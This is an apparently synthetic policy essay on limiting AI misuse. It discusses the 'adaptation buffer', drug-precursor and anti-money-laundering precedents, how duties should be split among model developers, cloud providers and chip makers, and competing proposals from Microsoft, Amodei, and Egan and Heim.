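### Preparing defences during the adaptation buffer

Delay can also protect people who never identify their attacker. A hospital that uses the time to repair a software flaw is safer from everyone who might have exploited it. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She describes an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. During that time, society can prepare for what it knows bad actors will soon be able to do.

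Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that all three may have a place, but thinks falling costs make it a mistake to try to keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

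A government that wants to know who is building the most powerful AI systems can keep watching the largest computing clusters, because those systems need more and more chips. Stopping AI from helping someone make a known virus means controlling a fixed level of capability, which takes fewer chips to reach each year. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit who can build a world-class cluster.

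Lennart Heim also expects compute controls to work for a limited period, because enforcing the same capability limit would eventually require monitoring ordinary computers. Heim sees the years gained as a chance to build defences, partly with the stronger models that governments and large companies will still have. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise calls adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

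Estimates of the buffer's length depend on which event ends it.

| Event that ends the buffer | Estimated length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download a model of similar general ability | 4 to 8 months in most 2026 estimates | Epoch AI, CAISI |
| Anyone can download a model of similar hacking ability | 4 to 7 months | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI |
| A similar model runs on a consumer graphics chip | A year or less | Epoch AI, 2025 |
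| A task that needed a world-class cluster runs on a gaming laptop | Often "a couple of years" | Toner, 2025 |

Toner's figure is a rough judgement, while the others come from comparisons of test scores. For someone who can rent or buy a few servers, the buffer ends when a suitable open-weight model appears, so the estimates in months are the relevant ones. The buffer can end sooner if someone steals a closed model's weights or finds a jailbreak that keeps working.

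Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier, so that preparations begin before it exists. The time available is

*months of warning before the capability appears + months until it is widely available.*

Suppose testers foresee a new hacking ability three months before it appears, and an open-weight model matches it five months after it appears. Defenders then have eight months to prepare. If hospitals need a year to replace their vulnerable systems, they will be exposed for four months. Delaying the open-weight model by four months would close the gap, and so would forecasting the ability four months earlier. But neither would help if the hospitals used the extra time to put off the work.

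Early access for defenders makes better use of the same period. The "trusted partners" in the US executive order of June 2026, for example, can look for flaws in their own systems with a model that attackers don't yet have. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fixes existed but users didn't have them yet.

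For computer security, Toner also suggests training for the companies that run critical infrastructure and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists as sketches. Some of these measures take years, far longer than the current lag between closed and open-weight models.

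They therefore have to start from forecasts. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to doing so. More than a year of it has now passed.

Toner says her strategy could fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. It could also fail if several new dangers arrive together or if infrastructure companies prove very hard to reform. She still prefers adaptation because defences against a known danger remain useful after everyone has the model.

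### What happened when drug makers lost their suppliers

In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that provided more than half of the chemical ingredients for the country's illegal methamphetamine, a test of how much delay cutting off a key supply could cause. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, drug use among arrested people, and crime before and after the closures.

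The price tripled, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35% and use among arrested people by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

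The closures worked for a while because two companies controlled so much of the supply. Later rules restricted sales of cold medicines containing an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. US states introduced these rules at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg to estimate their effects in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). They estimate that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but they found no evidence that consumption changed. Many small producers stopped, and users apparently bought from other suppliers.

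By the mid-2010s, Mexico had become the main supplier. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites government figures showing that US production fell 56% between 2010 and 2015. Yet between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56% to 92%. Use declined for a few years after the cold-medicine rules, then rose 195% between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. Other causes may have contributed to that rise, so it doesn't prove that the rules failed.

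The 1995 closures are a useful precedent for cutting off a concentrated supply, such as advanced chips or access to the best closed models. They suggest that the first effects can be large but that suppliers adapt within months. The precedent is less useful for models that can be copied, because a methamphetamine producer needs new ingredients every week, while a downloaded model doesn't run out. Stopping the model's distribution later does nothing about existing copies.

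Methamphetamine also has many paying customers, which gives new suppliers a strong reason to enter the market. Fraud and ransomware make money too, and criminals can sell each other jailbreaks and altered models. A person who wants to cause a pandemic has no comparable market. Friction may therefore have a more lasting effect on that person than on fraudsters, although the drug studies can't show this.

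### What bank checks achieve

Most proposals for cloud checks are based on the rules against money laundering. Those rules have two parts, identity checks and reports of suspicious activity, which researchers have studied separately.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify their customers. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries. A front company set up by a firm that skipped the checks could rent chips under its own name.

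Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the European Union investigated only about 10% of the many reports they received. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money that authorities recover.

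The figures for recovered money don't measure how many criminals the checks deter or how much they raise the cost of laundering. Bank reports also help investigators. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that 72% of their personnel had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Bank checks therefore appear to be much better at helping to solve crimes than at stopping money in transit. Records of who rented which chips could help investigators in the same way.

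Solving a crime later is less valuable when the harm is irreversible. The victims of a biological attack gain little from a conviction. Investigators may also have less time to act. A money launderer may use the same banks for years, which gives them many chances, but a hacker may need rented chips for only a weekend. Money launderers usually have to bring their money into the banking system eventually, whereas someone who runs a model at home may never deal with a cloud provider.

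In other respects, the comparison may be too pessimistic about AI. Banks look for criminal payments that look ordinary among billions of others, and stopping one more makes little difference to crime as a whole. An AI check that stopped a single mass killing could justify years of fruitless reports, but nobody can estimate well how likely a check is to stop one.

### The case that friction only slows misuse

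Critics of friction argue that determined people will get around it, that it makes officials feel safer than they are, and that it mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. There is some evidence for each objection.

Displacement is the best-documented problem. Methamphetamine production moved to Mexico, for example. Small producers had dominated the Czech methamphetamine market, but *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved after the country regulated the drug's ingredients. The study found no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, and it warns that such rules can favour organised groups. Of the 37 precursor measures that researchers had evaluated by 2023, 14 had worked and 23 had not.

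Displacement can do more damage in AI than in the drug market, because people may move from a service that can raise an alarm to a machine that nobody watches. Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model, and the developer's monitoring catches 30 of them in time. The developer then introduces a strict identity check. If 20 people give up, 40 switch to models on their own machines and 40 stay, the monitoring catches 12 of those who stay. The total prevented is

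*20 + 12 = 32,*

which is hardly better than before. If only 10 gave up and 50 switched, the total would fall to 22, and the check would have made things worse. If 40 gave up and 20 switched, it would rise to 52.

No study has measured these shares for AI. People who switch get a weaker model than they wanted, at least for some months, and some will fail because of it. That makes displacement less harmful where the best models are much more capable than the open ones. Where an older model is good enough, as it may be for writing fraudulent messages, a strict check at one company may achieve very little.

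False confidence is harder to measure, but both precedents show how it could arise. After the cold-medicine rules, the number of laboratories fell by more than a third, but people took as much of the drug as before. An official who looked only at the number of laboratories might have missed this. At Reedley, the CDC reported "no evidence" of the most strictly regulated pathogens without testing any vials, so someone who read only that conclusion could have thought the question was settled.

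An AI company could make the same mistake by counting banned accounts or hours of work per jailbreak. These numbers describe one obstacle, but the harm depends on what happens after it. Officials could reduce the danger by running exercises in which a tester behaves suspiciously and measuring how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can act. Nuclear sites use mock attacks for a similar purpose. These exercises don't remove the objection, because they cover only the threats their designers thought of.

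The burden on legitimate users grows with the number of people a check covers. If a check takes ten minutes and a provider has a million customers, those customers spend about 167,000 hours on it in total, or roughly 80 years of full-time work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns of much larger burdens if governments try to control AI as they control nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it to some degree only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

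This is a strong argument against trying to keep a capability from everyone forever, and Toner makes much the same one. It is weaker against delaying a few dangerous capabilities by some months, which needs no worldwide inspections. The downside of such a delay depends heavily on who has to wait. Keeping a new model from attackers for five months gives hospitals no head start if their security testers have to wait just as long. If the testers get through vetting in three weeks, they have more than four months to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model.

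## Which layer should carry which duty

Someone has to vet the people who test a hospital's security and detect gangs that rent chips to attack it. Lawmakers could give these duties to model developers, cloud providers or chip makers. To choose between them, lawmakers can ask whether a company has the information to recognise misuse, the ability to act on it and an incentive to try, and whether the law can reach that company.

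A company can pass three of these tests and still be unable to carry out a duty well. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, Anthropic was subject to US law, could close any account and had strong reasons to comply. But it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it restricted access for everyone.

### Four tests

| Test | Model developer | Cloud provider | Chip maker |
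|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reads requests to models it hosts, but sees nothing of downloaded copies | Knows the customer's name, bills and chip use, but normally not their code or data | Knows the first buyer, the number of chips and the stated destination |
| Power to act | Can refuse a request, ban an account or hold back a model | Can cut off a customer's chips | Can refuse a sale, but has little control afterwards |
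| Incentive | Fears scandal and regulation, but loses customers if it refuses too much | Earns money from every hour of use | Earns money from every sale |
| Legal reach | US law reaches the leading closed developers, but few of the leading open-weight ones | US law reaches the largest providers, but not many small ones abroad | US law reaches Nvidia, but not every reseller |

Developers have mixed incentives. A developer may lose customers if its model helps in a notorious attack, but it may also lose them to a less careful competitor if it is too cautious. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can lead to "a race to the bottom".

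Cloud providers have less reason to look for misuse. Someone who rents eight H100s for a weekend pays about $2,150, so a $500 investigation would consume nearly a quarter of that. Few people would blame Nvidia for a phishing email written on its chips, and the company loses track of many chips once a reseller has them. Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports an indictment alleging that a chief executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

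Poor incentives are the easiest of these weaknesses for a government to fix. A large enough fine gives a cloud provider a reason to investigate its customers, but the provider still has to find out what those customers intend, which usually means reading private data or adding new functions to chips. Applying the rules to companies abroad requires agreements with other governments.

### Three cases

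Suppose someone asks a closed model for help growing a dangerous virus. The developer can read the request, refuse it, ban the user and tell the authorities. If the developer is an American company, US law can require it to do so. The developer's cloud provider sees only one large customer, the developer. The developer should therefore carry the main duty, because a second check by the cloud provider would add costs but almost no information.

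The cloud provider still has to protect the model's weights from theft, and a university can confirm that the user works in one of its laboratories. If a cloud company hosts the model under licence, it may hold the account records while the developer writes the safety policy. The law should then specify which of them has to respond to an alarm, because otherwise the matter is left to their contract, which outsiders may never see.

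In the next case, a gang downloads Kimi K3, removes its refusals and rents 24 H100s for a weekend to break into hospitals. Moonshot, the Chinese developer, can't see this and couldn't stop it. The cloud provider can cut the gang off and is subject to US law if it is American, but it can't easily distinguish the attack from ordinary work.

A cloud provider is better placed to identify the gang afterwards, from its rental records. Its duties should therefore be to verify the identity of everyone who rents AI chips, keep records and act quickly on complaints. If the gang used a company that hosts Kimi K3 for paying customers, that company could read the requests and should have the same duties as a closed model's developer.

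The gang could also buy three servers for about $600,000 and run the same model on them, with no cloud provider to check it. The sale would be legal, and the seller would have an invoice but no way to turn the servers off. A register of chips could give police a list of buyers to investigate after an attack, but it wouldn't warn them beforehand and might omit second-hand buyers.

No company in the AI supply chain can reliably prevent this attack. The responsibility falls on software makers who fix flaws, hospitals that install the fixes and police who trace ransom payments. If the group wanted to make a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA might have the best chance of noticing.

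### Microsoft's package

Microsoft's proposals, which Brad Smith published in a blog post and a white paper on 8 December 2026, spread duties across the whole supply chain. Microsoft argues that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone" because each kind of company sees different risks and controls different safeguards.

*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. It would require government tests of frontier models before release and let the government halt the release of any model it considered too dangerous. The law would also bar private companies from developing AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight.

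Microsoft also wants lawmakers to authorise stronger measures in advance. The government could start by demanding information, tests or safeguards, and go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power. Cloud providers would presumably have to enforce that restriction. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 some computing power might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company such as Microsoft or Anthropic.

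The customer checks would apply to people seeking frontier-scale compute or special access to high-risk capabilities. Providers would find out who ultimately controls that access and watch for signs of serious misuse, evasion or a stolen account. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would extend them to intermediaries such as resellers. It also reports that Microsoft already applies such checks on Foundry, its service for building with AI models.

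Smith says these checks could add a layer of protection for open-weight models, according to The News International. How much protection they add depends on what triggers them. A gang that puts downloaded weights on rented chips doesn't ask anyone for access to a high-risk capability, so only the amount of compute could trigger a check. If the trigger were the number of operations it took to train GPT-4, the gang could run its 24 H100s at 30% of their top speed for about 89 years before reaching it:

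*2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (24 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 2.8 billion seconds.*

So a trigger at frontier scale could help the government find a company training a powerful new open-weight model, but it would miss most people who misuse an existing one. To reach them, Microsoft's plan would need a basic identity check for much smaller customers.

The proposed tests have a similar gap. Constantin reports that Microsoft would test only models at the "true frontier" and leave out open-weight models, so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. KBY Technologies describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models below the frontier. Both would exempt today's open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier.

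A model can fall behind the frontier and still be dangerous. A US developer says one of Z.ai's open-weight models builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the government's current reviews. A rule that covered only frontier models would not require anyone to test the Z.ai model. It would be better to require testing for any model that reaches a fixed level of capability.

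Smith's support for a clear legal power follows a year of improvised government intervention. Stan reported in *Brad Smith* (2026) that in July, after abrupt export-control moves on Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. According to Giella, by December he was praising the administration for informally pressing companies to delay releases or test more. These positions are compatible if he liked the results but wanted the government to achieve them through published rules.

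Smith may not get a law soon. KBY Technologies, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill. Smith concedes that agencies may lack skilled staff, move slowly or come under the influence of the companies they oversee. He proposes more public funding, objective regulators and court review.

### Duties on frontier developers

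Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan puts most duties on the companies that train the most capable models. In his view, whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

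The plan would be most effective against the request for help with a virus, because outside testers could check whether a closed model's safeguards work. Much of the rest of the plan aims to slow AI progress so that safety research can keep up. The plan offers little protection against the gang running Kimi K3, because Moonshot is outside US jurisdiction and the gang already has the weights.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in National Review, reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A week later, Microsoft agreed with many of them in its own package. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, responded that a broad consensus was forming around mandatory testing and federal legislation, and offered to help. OpenAI has supported independent testing, capability thresholds and incident reporting, but Giella describes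 it as more cautious than Anthropic about giving the government more power to block models.

A law also has to define which developers it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating a company as a whole if its annual spending on AI research or compute passes a certain level. The rules would apply to how the company operates as well as to what each model can do. A spending threshold could cover a small but dangerous biology model from a large developer, which a threshold for training compute would miss. It would still miss the same model from a university laboratory with a modest budget.

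### Compute first or resilience first

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme is the clearest proposal to rely mainly on the compute layer. They call compute "a key node for oversight and control" because frontier developers need so much of it and often rent it from US companies. The scheme's checks on large cloud customers work for developers from any country, even careless or uncooperative ones, as long as they rent from a provider that follows the rules.

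The scheme would do nothing about a harmful request to a closed model, and it would detect the gang with 24 rented chips only if the government greatly lowered the threshold. Egan and Heim left those dangers to other safeguards.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, "must become central". They favour a broad range of defences but consider resilience the most neglected. They wrote the essay to announce STABL, a non-profit that will study how AI affects society.

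*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for putting most defences against misuse closer to the victim. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a fraudulent message regardless of which model wrote it.

Resilience is the only approach that helps in all three cases. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether the gang rents its servers or owns them, and better disease monitoring would help against a new pathogen.

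Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society. This is a problem for their own proposal, because hospitals and water companies change slowly too. Resilience also costs money, and it isn't obvious why a hospital should pay for protection against products that AI companies profit from.

The table compares what each proposal would do in the three cases.

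| Proposal | Main duties fall on | Virus request to a closed model | Open-weight model on rented servers | Same model on owned servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Developers, cloud providers and governments | Tests before release, checks on high-risk access | Customer checks, if the trigger is low enough | Stronger defences for likely targets |
| Amodei | Frontier developers | Outside tests of safeguards | Little, if the developer is abroad | Little, if the developer is abroad |
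| Egan and Heim | Cloud providers | Nothing | Checks only on very large customers | Nothing |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions across society | Stronger defences against disease | Stronger defences against hacking | Stronger defences against hacking |

Microsoft's package has an entry in every column partly because it borrows from the other approaches. It includes measures to protect critical infrastructure and screen DNA orders, and it would have governments prepare for a capability in the months before it spreads. Its breadth is also a risk, since Congress could pass only the parts that companies like.

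### Companies with an interest in the rules

The same companies often work at several layers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 AI developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. So the largest cloud companies and the leading chip maker also build models. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

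Microsoft rates the risk of its own most advanced models as low, medium, high or critical under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). A cloud company with its own models would face conflicts of interest if it also had to check other developers. It might go easy on a developer it has invested in, or use a rival's customer file to learn about the rival's plans. The government could reduce the risk of such misuse by requiring separate compliance staff and having reports sent only to a public body. Leniency is harder to prevent because an outsider would have to notice that the company had failed to report something.

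Open-weight models raise another conflict. In a 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft, 25 American technology companies and organisations argued that these models make AI cheaper and more widely available. Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight* lists Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Palantir among the signatories. People who download a model need chips to run it, so Nvidia and the cloud companies gain business when open-weight models spread. The News International makes the same point about cloud providers, which would no longer depend on a few large developers for demand.

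Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. SmarterX, an AI training company, observes that every signature has a business case behind it, and so does Anthropic's refusal. Microsoft rents out chips, so its proposal to exempt open-weight models from testing and instead check cloud customers fits its interests too. The proposal could still be right, because a cloud provider is the last company that can refuse someone who has downloaded a model.

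Critics also say the rules would protect large companies from competition. In *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, Endicott (2026) accuses Microsoft of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals" and of not following the rules it recommends. Microsoft answers that testing would apply only at the frontier and that larger cloud providers should share their checking tools with smaller ones.

This answers the complaint fairly well for small model developers, who would be exempt, but less well for small cloud providers. A small provider given free software would still have to pay staff to review its alarms, and may not want to depend on a competitor's tools to decide which customers to accept. Smith's remark about national laboratories is some evidence that he isn't only protecting Microsoft, since the company would lose business if it happened. But the remark is about 2029, so Microsoft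 gives up little by making it in 2026.

Anthropic faces similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public and claimed its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

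Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it, and replies that the company has tried to put caution before speed. His plan would both help and hurt Anthropic's interests. A waiting period delays the leading company's next model, but if every competitor has to wait too, the leader may keep its advantage. Because the government would enforce the plan and outsiders would do some of the testing, the public wouldn't have to rely on Amodei's good intentions.

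### How checks work together

If the gang uses a coding assistant to attack a hospital, several organizations may each see a small part of the crime. The model's host sees requests for exploit code, the cloud provider sees a new customer with an odd payment card, and the hospital sees someone probing its network. None of these is strong evidence alone. Someone who could connect them might stop the attack, but all three organizations would have to report what they see in compatible terms and to the same place.

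Companies at different layers don't yet have common definitions. *Beyond the Binary* found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish a model's weights, and it found large differences in safety practices between companies and countries. But companies at different layers can agree on terms. In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published a shared classification of the risks of open-weight models (Scovetta 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). It is meant for businesses that use the models, but a host and a cloud provider could use a similar list for misuse to determine which events to report.

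Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* describes an earlier example. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before release, and a joint board carried out the reviews. This meant a cloud provider and a developer applied the same definitions to the same model. But both companies stood to make money from the release, so a board like this can't replace an independent check.

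Microsoft's white paper calls for coordinated reporting channels. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and they could share near misses and warning signs under legal protection. The distinction makes sense because a company that expects punishment for every near miss has a reason to keep quiet. Governments would also use the same basic fields in their incident reports and name a contact point in each country, so that a warning from Japan reaches the right officials in Washington.

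KBY Technologies, citing The Next Web, says the deadline for reporting a serious incident is 72 hours after a company confirms it. That is quick enough to warn other possible victims, but a gang that rents chips for a weekend would have finished by then. A body that hopes to interrupt attacks would also need a faster channel for unconfirmed suspicions, with staff on duty at weekends. It would need to be able to ask other companies about the same customer and make a named official responsible for each serious alert. In the Reedley case, the authorities had a clue for years, but nobody was responsible for following it up.

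Putting all these reports in one place is also dangerous, because most of the people in them will be innocent and a thief or an abusive government could learn a lot from the collection. Short retention periods and court approval for wider searches would limit the damage, but they would also leave investigators with less information.

### How checks fail together

Extra checks add less protection when they share a weakness or when companies rely too much on each other. Suppose a gang has to deal with an application maker, a model host and a cloud provider, and each would notice 40% of such gangs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one notices is

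*1 − 0.6³ = 78%.*

But if all three buy their identity checks from the same supplier, one forged passport could get past all of them. In the worst case, the three together would catch only the 40% that a single company would have caught.

They may also relax because they assume someone else is checking. If each company cuts its effort and notices only 20% of gangs, the chance becomes

*1 − 0.8³ = 49%.*

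This could happen without any of them breaking a rule. The application maker may believe that the host filters dangerous requests. The host may know only the application maker, whose documents are in order, and assume that the application maker has vetted its users. The cloud provider may see that the host is a respectable company and investigate no further. Someone with a stolen card could then use the model without any of the three companies checking who they are.

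A law can make this less likely by naming one company as responsible for each check. The company that deals directly with the user could be responsible for checking identity, and the company that runs the model could be responsible for checking for harmful requests. International banking standards already work somewhat like this, since a bank may rely on another institution's customer check but remains responsible if the check was bad. An AI company in the same position would have a reason to ask for evidence before trusting its partner. Regulators could also send test customers with false papers through the whole chain to see whether anyone stops them.
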